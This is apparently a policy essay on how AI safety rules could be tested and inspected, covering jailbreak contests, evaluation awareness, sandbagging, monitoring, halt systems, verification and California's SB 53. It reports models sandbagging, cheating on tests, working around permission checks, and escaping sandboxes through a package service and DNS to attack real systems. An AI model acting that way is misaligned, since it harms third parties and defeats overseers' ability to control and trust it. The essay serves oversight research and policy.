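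Gray Swan (2025), a company that tests AI security, held a month-long contest with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times (3.4%). At that rate, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can learn from each attempt, so they may need fewer. The 3.4% rate depends on the participants' skill and the $171,800 in prizes as well as on the models, so we can't assume the models would fail at the same rate elsewhere. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, 464 people later made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model was broken at least once.

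A rule could instead set a minimum difficulty for attacks. For example, it could require that a team with specified skills fail to break the safeguards within 200 hours, as in the break-in test for model weights. This comes closer to measuring what matters about attackers, but the result goes out of date when somebody publishes a better attack method.

Ordinary use also changes. For example, someone may connect a model that was safe as a chatbot to a company's email and bank accounts. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that developers update their models frequently, so a single evaluation at launch is not enough. They want standards to state which changes require a new assessment. All copies of a model share the same weights, so an input that defeats one copy is likely to defeat the others. A million copies therefore give much less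 protection against a common fault than a million separately designed systems would.

### Models that recognise tests

Even a perfect sample of real requests wouldn't be enough if the model behaved differently in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether a user or an evaluator would receive the output, and used the answers to score how much the transcript resembled a test.

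For a randomly chosen pair of one test and one real transcript, the models gave the test the higher score 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model (counting ties as half). Guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The experiment measures how well models can tell tests from real transcripts when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble a developer's traffic.

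A tester might hope that a model will say when it has noticed a test, but models often don't. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, includes these results from the UK AI Security Institute:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned that it might be in a test | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
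| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 was the best of the three at recognising tests but mentioned them least. A regulator who relied on such remarks would have wrongly ranked it last. The frequency of these remarks doesn't follow a steady trend, since Anthropic found significantly more of them in Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, than in earlier models.

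*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar mismatch in six models with public weights. It identified a pattern of internal activity that differs between prompts addressed to a user and prompts addressed to an evaluator. In every model, this pattern also helped to separate real conversations from test questions. Yet an AI grader found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of the models' answers, and the pattern barely predicted which answers would mention a test.

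Apollo Research, a company that tests models for dangerous tendencies, also examined Opus 4.6. It found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model's outputs often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much without substantial further experiments and gave no formal assessment. A law that relied on such tests would have to specify who bears the burden of proof when the results are inconclusive.

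### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

A model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, but the size and even the direction of the effect vary. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how a model's own values bias its answers, reports that the bias fell greatly when researchers added a sentence telling the models that the prompt was a test of their behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say that it was in a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it.

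Other cues can make models less careful. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 models with public weights and found that presenting requests as hypothetical reduced firm refusals by 5.8 percentage points. In some comparisons, reframing a harmful request raised compliance by up to 30 points. However, Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test.

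These results are compatible, because an explicit announcement is a stronger cue than what a model infers on its own. But the effect of being tested depends on the model and the task, and can go in either direction, so a regulator cannot correct for it with a single adjustment. Halving the permitted failure rate, for example, would work only if every model failed half as often in tests as in use.

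### Models that underperform on purpose

If the law limits capability, a low score can be an advantage. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model hides what it can do. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were first scored on a general knowledge exam and then told to aim for a particular accuracy. Several closed models underperformed markedly. Because they were following instructions, this is evidence that they can sandbag, not that they are inclined to.

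Testers may not notice when a model deliberately does badly on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify those two by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It judged only one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would have averaged two and a half. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three of the others.

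The testers then got 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. They still classified only two correctly, but they found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. That may be enough for a capability limit, since the regulator only needs to know what the model can do. But a password is an artificial reason to underperform, and the training might not work on a model that sandbagged to pursue its own goals.

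So far, Anthropic has reported no sandbagging in its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 or Claude Mythos 5.1. This is somewhat reassuring, but the contest suggests that a careful search can miss sandbagging.

Capability scores can also be too high. The UK's AISI reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its capability evaluations. A model may seem to have solved a hard problem when it has exploited a flaw in the task. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that found information about the solution that they would not have had in the real setting. A capability limit could therefore ban a harmless model that cheated or allow a dangerous one that sandbagged.

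### How this differs from a firm that cheats

Volkswagen's software also detected tests and changed how the car behaved. But engineers wrote that software, and prosecutors could punish the company. A model may learn to treat tests differently without the developer intending it, so the test may mislead the developer too. Fines can still give the developer a reason to look for the problem. A developer could also cheat deliberately, and the models with passwords show that this is technically possible.

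Searching the code is less helpful for AI models than for cars. Contag and colleagues could search car software for curves that matched a published driving test, but an AI model contains no such curves. Researchers can look for internal signs that a model recognises a test, as Heidari and colleagues did, but the results are less certain. They can also alter a copy of the model, which is harder to do with a car. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. A law that relied on this method would have to give testers access to the model's weights.

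Measuring cars' emissions on the road exposed Volkswagen's cheating on laboratory tests, and a similar approach is possible for AI. Li and colleagues describe a method in which testers take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the model under test write a new one. This gives the model much less evidence that it is being tested. But the method requires access to users' conversations and can't cover uses that don't exist yet.

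### Does a test need a causal theory?

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) makes a more fundamental objection, arguing that a test can support regulation only if a causal theory links its result to later behaviour. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because a smaller deceleration means a smaller force. Drug regulators similarly use biology and chemistry to decide which patients a trial should include.

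Nobody has such a theory for deep learning, the method behind current AI models, which picks up whatever patterns in the training data are useful. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with a list of safe and dangerous requests. By chance, all the dangerous ones contain the word "help". A toy that refuses every request containing that word would pass, but might still explain bomb-building to a child who asks for "instructions". They conclude that no set of test questions, however large, can show how a model will behave in future.

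This seems too strong, because a random sample can support a prediction without a causal theory. Pollsters can estimate how a country will vote without knowing why people vote as they do. If the regulator tests the toy on a random sample of the questions children actually ask, next week's failure rate should be similar, as long as neither the children nor the toy changes. In reply to a related suggestion, Stanovsky and colleagues say that developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes will fit it to the quirks of that test, even if the questions are secret. Drawing new questions after the developer has finished the model would avoid this, but it would not solve the problems of attackers, new uses and models that recognise tests.

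A good causal theory isn't sufficient either. Engineers understood diesel engines very well when Volkswagen's cars passed their emission tests.

Bisconti and Galisai accept that AI is hard to test but think standards can make the results much more useful. A standard could require developers to report confidence intervals, repeat tests with slightly different prompts, and let outside laboratories rerun them. It would count a result as reproducible if the measured property stayed stable, even if the model's exact words changed. This would help a regulator compare models and catch lucky results. But a stable result might still not predict behaviour outside the test, which is Stanovsky and colleagues' main concern.

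The objection is also much weaker when a model fails a test. If a model gives a tester working instructions for a weapon, we can conclude without a theory of deep learning that it can give them to someone else. A limit can therefore keep some dangerous models off the market even if passing the test proves little.

Stanovsky and colleagues would instead require that a human oversee and intervene in every high-risk use, and that low-risk products carry warning labels. Such human oversight is a design standard and an operated measure. They acknowledge that the person might become a "rubber stamp" who approves everything.

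### Comparing how often models cheat

The case for a legal limit is strongest for failures that are common enough to count, and cheating on tasks seems to be one of them. Suppose testers put five AI models through 25 scenarios and find that the models cheat in 1%, 4%, 8%, 50% and 60% of runs.

Testers could measure differences this large with 1,000 independent runs per model, rather than millions. The margin of error would be about three percentage points for the worst model, and a score of 1% would mean a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%. A limit of 10% would clearly separate the first three models from the last two. Developers can meet that limit, since the first three models already do.

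But a score good enough for a comparison may not be good enough to justify banning a product. A law would first have to define cheating and deal with errors in detecting it. NIST warns that its cheating figures count what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model's behaviour. If the tool mostly catches clumsy cheating, a model could improve its score by cheating more skilfully.

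The average can also hide a serious weakness. If every scenario has the same number of runs, a model could average 1% by cheating in 25% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A regulator who cares most about that scenario, perhaps because it involves medical records, should set a separate limit for it. Repeated runs of one scenario also provide little evidence about untested scenarios, so adding scenarios may be more useful than adding runs.

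If sales depended on a safety test, developers would have a strong reason to train their models for it. European carmakers' official fuel figures became much less accurate after the EU attached fines to them. Using new, secret scenarios each year would make it harder to train for the test, if the regulator could keep them equally difficult. Li and colleagues recommend publishing test results together with how easily models recognise the test, which would help a regulator decide how far to trust a good score.

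The most important requirement is evidence that models with lower test scores also cheat less in real work, though the absolute numbers may be quite different. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company, the model worked around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. This figure can't be compared directly with a test score, because such workarounds are a narrower kind of behaviour than cheating in general. But a regulator could collect test scores and monitoring figures for many models and check whether the models rank in the same order on both. If they did, the score could support a limit even if it didn't show how often a model cheats in normal use.

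### Putting a number on the risk

A legislature couldn't work out from a limit on cheating how likely a catastrophe is. Aviation has numerical limits for very rare failures, but published assessments of AI risk can be much vaguer. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models as "low rather than very low". The company had become less certain after incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

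Anthropic also describes its capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in words. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. The danger is clear from these descriptions, but two competent inspectors could disagree about what counts as meaningful help.

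Bisconti and Galisai doubt that a general AI standard can set numerical thresholds for every use. A failure rate acceptable in content moderation might be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to define the tests and each sector to set its own limits, such as the minimum share of sick patients that a diagnostic tool must identify. Where nobody knows the right threshold, they suggest that developers release a system in stages and watch for early signs of harm.

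This is a practical way to set limits for a medical tool, because hospitals have many patients and eventually learn who was ill. A catastrophe caused by a general-purpose model isn't specific to one sector, and there are no past cases to count. Waiting for early signs is also less helpful if the first sign could be the catastrophe itself.

An estimate of that risk has to combine several uncertain numbers. For example, experts might estimate how likely it is that someone tries to make a biological weapon, that the model gives them decisive help, that the safeguards fail, and that the weapon works. Suppose they multiply these four estimates and get a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, but each estimate could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent and partly cancel out, the true risk could plausibly be between about 1 in 1,100 and 1 in 90,000. If all four estimates are too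 low, it could be as high as 1 in 120.

A developer could then meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 by choosing slightly more optimistic assumptions, and an inspector would struggle to prove the estimate wrong. The law could require independent experts, published assumptions and a standard method of calculation. But an inspector would then mostly check how the developer produced the estimate, so the rule would work much like a management-based requirement.

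## Which AI safety practices and architectures can an outsider observe?

An inspector can check whether a developer takes particular precautions, even if the inspector can't measure the chance of a catastrophe. The table lists eight practices that a law could require. Nobody has measured how much harm each one prevents, so the last column is based on judgement.

| Practice | What an inspector would see | How a developer could fake it | Built in or operated | Link to less harm |
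|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting training compute | Chip counts, electricity bills, job records | Leave out part of the training | Neither, since it is only a report | Weak |
| Security for model weights | Locks, access lists, limits on outgoing data | Keep another copy elsewhere | Some of each | Strong for theft, but not for misuse by customers |
| Isolation from the internet | Failed attempts to connect | Reconnect after the visit | Built in if no route exists, operated if software blocks it | Strong during training and tests |
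| Logging | Records that match other records | Never record some events | Operated | Weak by itself |
| Monitoring | The share of activity covered, and alerts for planted violations | Leave some jobs out, or ignore alerts | Operated | Fairly strong if people act on alerts |
| Halt mechanism | A timed stop of a running job | Exclude some jobs | Operated | Strong once someone notices a problem |
| Readable reasoning | What the model writes as it works | Train it to write innocent-looking reasoning | A property of the model that further training can remove | Uncertain |
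| Named approvals | A signed and dated decision | Sign without reading | Operated | Weak and indirect |

Many of these safety measures can look fine on paper without working. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns legal duties into a list of checks, divided into controls, which concern procedures and documents, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. It classes a manual override as a control, and the assessor confirms that a person can take over the system at any time. The assessor could do this by reading the manual or by taking over the system, but only taking over the system would reveal an override that doesn't work.

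### Computing power and stolen weights

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers calculate it themselves, but an outsider can work out the maximum their hardware could perform in a given time. Suppose a rule applies above 10²⁶ operations. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need at least 116 days to perform that many, or about 290 days at 40% of full speed. An inspector who counts the chips could therefore rule out a training run of that size at a site that opened two months ago.

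A developer could still stay below the threshold on paper by splitting training between several sites and reporting only one. Compute is also a poor measure of danger, because a developer with better methods needs less of it. It is more useful as a trigger for regulators to examine a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with the company's legal duties, relies on compute thresholds in this way. The *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's own policy on severe risks, doesn't depend on them.

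Security for model weights is easier to describe in general terms than to specify precisely enough to inspect. *Claude 4 You*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's announcement, made when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, of "increased internal security measures that make it harder to steal model weights". An inspector would need something more definite, such as a device that limits how fast data can leave the building over the network. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and the device lets out 1 megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy them. An inspector can measure that speed in minutes, but only at the exits and for the copies that the developer discloses, and the device wouldn't stop a thief from carrying the weights out on a disk.

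### Keeping models off the internet

In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ran a cybersecurity evaluation in an environment that should have had no internet access. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got out and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the route. The models wrote files to an internal service for bringing in software packages, used it as a message board between agents that should have been separate, and reached the internet through it.

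Anthropic's models also reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Claude had been told that it was in a simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs.

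In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further, less serious cases. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the suspension will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents.

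OpenAI made a similar change and now trains frontier models offline, behind three barriers. A sandbox limits what each model can do, a virtual machine (a simulated computer) separates the model's work from the physical computer it runs on, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

A rule that only required isolation would probably not have prevented the July incidents, because both environments were already supposed to be offline. An inspector has to test the isolation by trying to get out. This can take a lot of skill, because the opening may be in a part of the system that people don't think of as an internet connection. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its isolation, an agent sent questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses.

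OpenAI has since used its strongest models to attack its own barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found, among other things, ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. An inspector working for a week with a laptop would probably have missed some of these. A regulator could therefore ask for the records of such attacks, including the successful ones, and repeat a few of the attacks to check whether the developer has closed the gaps.

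Ordinary setup mistakes matter too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company reviewed recent internal evaluations and found no model that had broken out of its sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems. It did find several sandboxes that staff had misconfigured, and models had exploited the errors, though without compromising anything outside.

Isolation is closest to a built-in measure when it is physical. If no cable leads from the training cluster to the outside, no change of settings will connect it. A data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction, would let researchers bring in software without giving the model a way to send anything back. But researchers also need to take out results and finished models, so the cluster needs an exit that someone controls.

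The scope of the rule matters as much as its strictness. All four incidents that Anthropic had disclosed by September came from tests built by the same outside partner, so a rule limited to the developer's own buildings might not have covered them. OpenAI lets employees use models outside the isolated environment before release, to see how they behave in real work. A rule about training and tests would not apply at that stage, when a model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code.

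Isolation also makes testing less realistic, because a model can more easily recognise an environment without a real internet as a test, and testers can't see how it treats real websites. But telling the model that a system is real is no substitute for isolation. In its assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions.

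### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers the company's safeguards from training to release, including a central system that can stop research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* puts the delay between a decision to intervene and the end of the model's output at no more than 35 seconds. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from a Chinese news site, explains the steps:

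1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identification number of the job.
2. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If someone has cancelled the job, the software refuses. It keeps a temporary copy of the permissions, which is why the delay can reach 35 seconds.
4. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service recovers.

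It is unusually easy for an outsider to check whether running jobs stop when ordered to. An inspector can pick a running job, order a stop and time it. If 59 randomly chosen jobs all stop in time, the inspector can be 95% confident that the mechanism works for at least 95% of jobs. By contrast, proving that a model almost never causes a disaster could take millions of trials. The inspector can also switch off Control Room for part of the cluster and see whether the jobs there stop.

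A developer could cheat by running a few jobs outside Control Room. Control Room's own list would not include those jobs, so the inspector should choose jobs from the data centre's records of which chips are busy.

The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring detected the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The job stopped two and a half hours after that. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff who receive a highest-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can conclusively rule out a problem within 30 minutes. If this alert had that priority, staff took about five times as long as the policy allowed.

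The delay matters more when many agents work together. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. A team of that size would do about 97 agent-hours of work in 35 seconds, and 25,000 in two and a half hours. A law might therefore also limit the time between an alert and a stop, which an inspector could check in the logs. With such a limit, more false alarms would interrupt research, and developers would have a reason to make their monitors less sensitive.

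A halt also can't undo what a model has already done. If the model has started a program on someone else's computer, the program may keep running. OpenAI's system covers frontier research, and the company has separate ways to shut down a model in its services for customers. Neither would work on a stolen copy of the weights.

### Logs and monitoring

Logs prevent few problems by themselves, but they let a developer look for problems that nobody knew about at the time. Anthropic searched 481 million stored transcripts for cases like its cybersecurity incidents. It couldn't have done this if it had kept only final test scores.

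Buscemi and colleagues include tamper-evident logs in their list of checks. In a common design, each entry contains a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so anyone who changes an old entry also has to change all the later fingerprints. If the developer gives the latest fingerprint to the regulator every day, it can't change earlier entries without being detected. The developer can still fail to record an event, so the inspector needs other records, such as electricity use or network traffic, to find missing entries.

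Monitoring goes further than keeping records, because a person or system reads them quickly enough to act. OpenAI admitted in August that its monitoring had not covered all training and other activity in which models used tools. In the new arrangement, small detectors examine a model's internal activity for every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to slower, more powerful automated investigators. Rein and Kaufman (2026) reviewed OpenAI's monitoring for the evaluation group METR in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. They had to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI was monitoring, and they found several new vulnerabilities, so evidence that a safeguard exists doesn't prove that it covers everything.

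A regulator could set a minimum for how much of a developer's computing the monitoring records must cover. If the developer's chips spent a million hours running frontier models last month and the records covered 850,000 of them, the developer would have to explain the other 15%. As with the halt drills, the figure for total hours must come from a source other than the system under inspection.

Even full coverage is of little use if the monitor is bad or nobody responds to its alerts. The inspector could plant a harmless violation, such as a job that tries to read a forbidden file, and see who responds and when. Staff might learn to recognise these tests, as some models do, so the tests would need to vary.

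OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it covers, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. A working monitor should therefore use a noticeable amount of computing, which gives an inspector a rough way to detect when a developer claims to run a monitor but doesn't. The amount of computing required also gives a developer a good reason to reduce monitoring after the inspector leaves.

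### Which of the claims could become rules?

| Company's claim | Possible rule | Check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no live internet access in internal evaluations | No test of a frontier model may have access to an outside address | Try to connect from inside, without warning | Later changes, unless checks continue |
| OpenAI: frontier training is offline | No frontier training job may have a route to the internet | Trace the network and attack the barriers | Routes that nobody has found |
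| OpenAI: a halt takes at most 35 seconds | Every research job must stop within a minute of an order | Time random drills | The delay before the order |
| OpenAI: output stops if the halt system fails | The same | Switch the system off | Software that bypasses it |
| OpenAI: it monitors all frontier models in research | Monitors must cover a stated share of activity | Compare chip and monitoring records, and plant violations | Alerts that nobody acts on |
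| OpenAI: a model needs a safety review before each new stage | A named person must sign the review | Read the review and compare dates | A careless review |

The halt rule is the most precise. It is a performance standard for a single safeguard, and its result is easy to measure. The 35-second figure comes from a detail of one company's software that OpenAI is trying to remove, so legislators shouldn't simply copy it.

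OpenAI has called on governments to require developers to "secure the systems they control", but an inspector could not test compliance with that wording alone. Someone would still have to write rules like those in the table, and revise the isolation rule when models escape isolation in new ways.

### Reasoning that people can read

OpenAI checks how easy a model is to monitor, both during training and before release. A model whose written reasoning reveals an intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed ease of monitoring as the first safety check that all developers would share, but has not set a pass mark.

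One possible design standard would forbid architectures that reason without producing text. Some designs can feed a model's internal numbers back into its next step, and an inspector with access to the code could tell whether a model does this. But a model that has to write text can still leave things out, as the newer models in Lindsey's update do. The rule would also forbid a class of designs that might turn out to be cheaper or better.

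A developer could also make the evidence unreliable through training. If it rewards the model for reasoning that looks innocent, the model may learn to leave a bad plan out of its reasoning but still follow it. A second design standard could forbid developers from training on the content of the reasoning. An inspector would have to read the training code and confirm that the developer used it to train the released model.

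A performance standard would avoid some of these problems. Suppose testers find 200 runs in which a model altered files it should have left alone, which shows that it cheated. If the written reasoning reveals the cheating in 170 of these runs, the score is 85%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. But the sample includes only cheating that testers could detect without reading the reasoning. The score may not apply to other cases, which are the ones where the regulator most needs the reasoning.

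Requiring readable reasoning seems worthwhile as long as it adds little burden, because it gives monitors more to read. Relaxing another safeguard in exchange would be risky.

### Named approvals

A signature is the easiest of the listed practices to observe, but probably also the easiest to make meaningless. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. An inspector can check that each step happened, but it is harder to tell whether anyone thought carefully about the safeguards.

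Dates give an outsider a little evidence. An approval dated 3 May is suspicious if the test results arrived on 5 May. A long series of approvals without a delay or condition is also suspicious, although a careful developer might submit only models that are ready. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also calls for developers to document their safety arguments before a frontier training run continues, which would give the approver something definite to sign.

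A signature may be most useful after an accident. Someone who signs for a halt test that never took place has made a specific false statement, which may be easier to prove than the underlying violation, as in the bilge water case. The law should require the signature before employees start using a model outside isolation, because the model may have had access to the company's systems for months before its public release.

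### Checking a rival state

A national regulator can search a company's offices and fine it, but a rival government can do neither, and the host country will suspect any inspectors it sends of spying. If two states agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without telling the other, each has to find out what the other's known data centres are doing and whether it has secret ones.

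Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states could eventually use six largely independent approaches to verification. One relies on security features inside AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The approaches overlap deliberately, so that a state that defeats one may still get caught by another. The researchers warn that much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to break it.

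Large secret sites are easier to detect than small ones. A site with 100,000 of the chips described earlier would take at least 116 days to perform 10²⁷ operations. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the site needs 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellite images can show the power lines and cooling equipment. A hundred sites with 1,000 chips each would be far harder to distinguish from ordinary data centres, though training one model across them would be slower and more complicated.

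Chip records can narrow down where inspectors need to look. Few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so states could register each chip when it leaves the factory and require its owner to report where it goes. If a state declares 100,000 chips and inspectors find all of a random sample of 300, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the declared chips are missing. This check covers only registered chips, so it can't detect chips that someone smuggled or sold before the register began.

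At a declared site, the cables can give inspectors some evidence of how the chips are used. Training a large model usually needs very fast connections between thousands of chips, while answering users' questions can work with much smaller groups. If a state says that a site only serves users, inspectors could require slow links between the groups, which would take time and new equipment to change. But slow links wouldn't rule out some training methods that spend most of their time generating answers and need less communication between chips.

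Inspectors could check what a training run did by repeating parts of it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights during training, while the developer keeps records of how it trained the model. Inspectors can then repeat parts of the training from those records and check whether they get the same fingerprints. Suppose the developer divides a run into 10,000 equal segments and fakes 5% of them. If inspectors can recognise a fake segment by repeating it, repeating 60 random segments gives them about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake, using 0.6% of the original computing.

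The developer won't want to hand its data and weights to a foreign inspector. The two states could instead build a small sealed computing cluster that both have examined. The developer would load the segments onto it, and the cluster would report only whether the results match. Each side would have to trust that the other hadn't hidden something in the equipment. Chips also add numbers in a slightly different order on each run, which changes the results a little, so the comparison has to allow for small differences and still catch fraud.

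A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, so it would avoid the need for a shared cluster. For large models, though, producing the proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself.

The readiness ratings below are rough.

| Method | Readiness | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity data | Ready for large sites | Small or disguised sites |
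| Counting chips and checking cables | Ready if states allow inspectors in | Chips and sites that a state doesn't declare |
| Register of chip sales | Technically simple, but incomplete | Older and smuggled chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Ready in principle | Governments that punish people who talk |
| Security features inside chips | Partly ready | Owners who can take the chips apart |
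| Repeating training on a sealed cluster | Research | Trust in the equipment, and small differences in results |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a full training run | Research | Cost |

States could verify an agreement about the number and location of large data centres much sooner than one about what happens inside them. A requirement that both sides isolate their training from the internet would be especially difficult to verify, because foreign inspectors would need to examine the network closely, and what they learned could help their own government break into it.

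### How far the tanker comparison goes

Tanker owners around the world obeyed MARPOL's rule on separate ballast tanks, partly because shipyards, insurers and ports could all see whether a ship had them. Frontier AI has some of the same advantages, because it has few developers, and they depend on a small number of chip makers and on data centres that cost billions. A data centre is in one respect easier to inspect than a tanker, because it stays in one place and an inspector can return on any day.

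Software safeguards are much easier to undo than a ballast tank. An engineer can change a network setting or exclude a job from monitoring in minutes, then change it back before the next visit. A developer decides whether to apply the safeguards every time someone starts a job, rather than once at the shipyard as the tanker owner did. Most software safeguards therefore resemble the oily water separator, which worked only when the crew ran it.

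Developers have more to gain from dropping some of these practices than others. Switching off monitoring frees a lot of computing power for research. A halt system takes far fewer resources to keep available, so a developer gains less by removing it. Offline training is somewhere in between. OpenAI says that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but another break-in would also be expensive. By this reasoning, monitoring has the greatest need for frequent unannounced checks.

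AI also has no equivalent of the port, where a tanker has to go to unload and officials can detain it. An AI model can move between countries as a file and can do valuable work inside the company that made it. Regulators could bar developers from publicly releasing or selling a model until it passes an inspection, but this would miss models used only internally. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

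## What do current AI laws and proposals actually require?

Laws for frontier developers mostly require a company to write a safety plan and follow it, which makes them management-based. They also prescribe some practices, such as reporting an incident within a set number of days. None of the laws described here sets a maximum failure rate for a frontier model or a maximum chance of a catastrophe. A government can therefore often hold a developer to its own promises, but it has much less basis to act if those promises are weak.

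As of early December 2026, California's law and the European Union's duties for general-purpose models are in force. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois's main duties start a year later.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since the start of 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the act covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliated companies also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

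Both numbers determine which developers are covered. The compute figure includes later training, so a developer that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to build a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it is covered. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change these definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

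A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, and then follow it. The subjects include the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its protection of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its models internally. The law doesn't set any of the thresholds or say how good the safeguards must be. Another subject is the use of outside assessors, but a developer could probably comply by explaining that it rarely uses them.

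The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

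When it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule.

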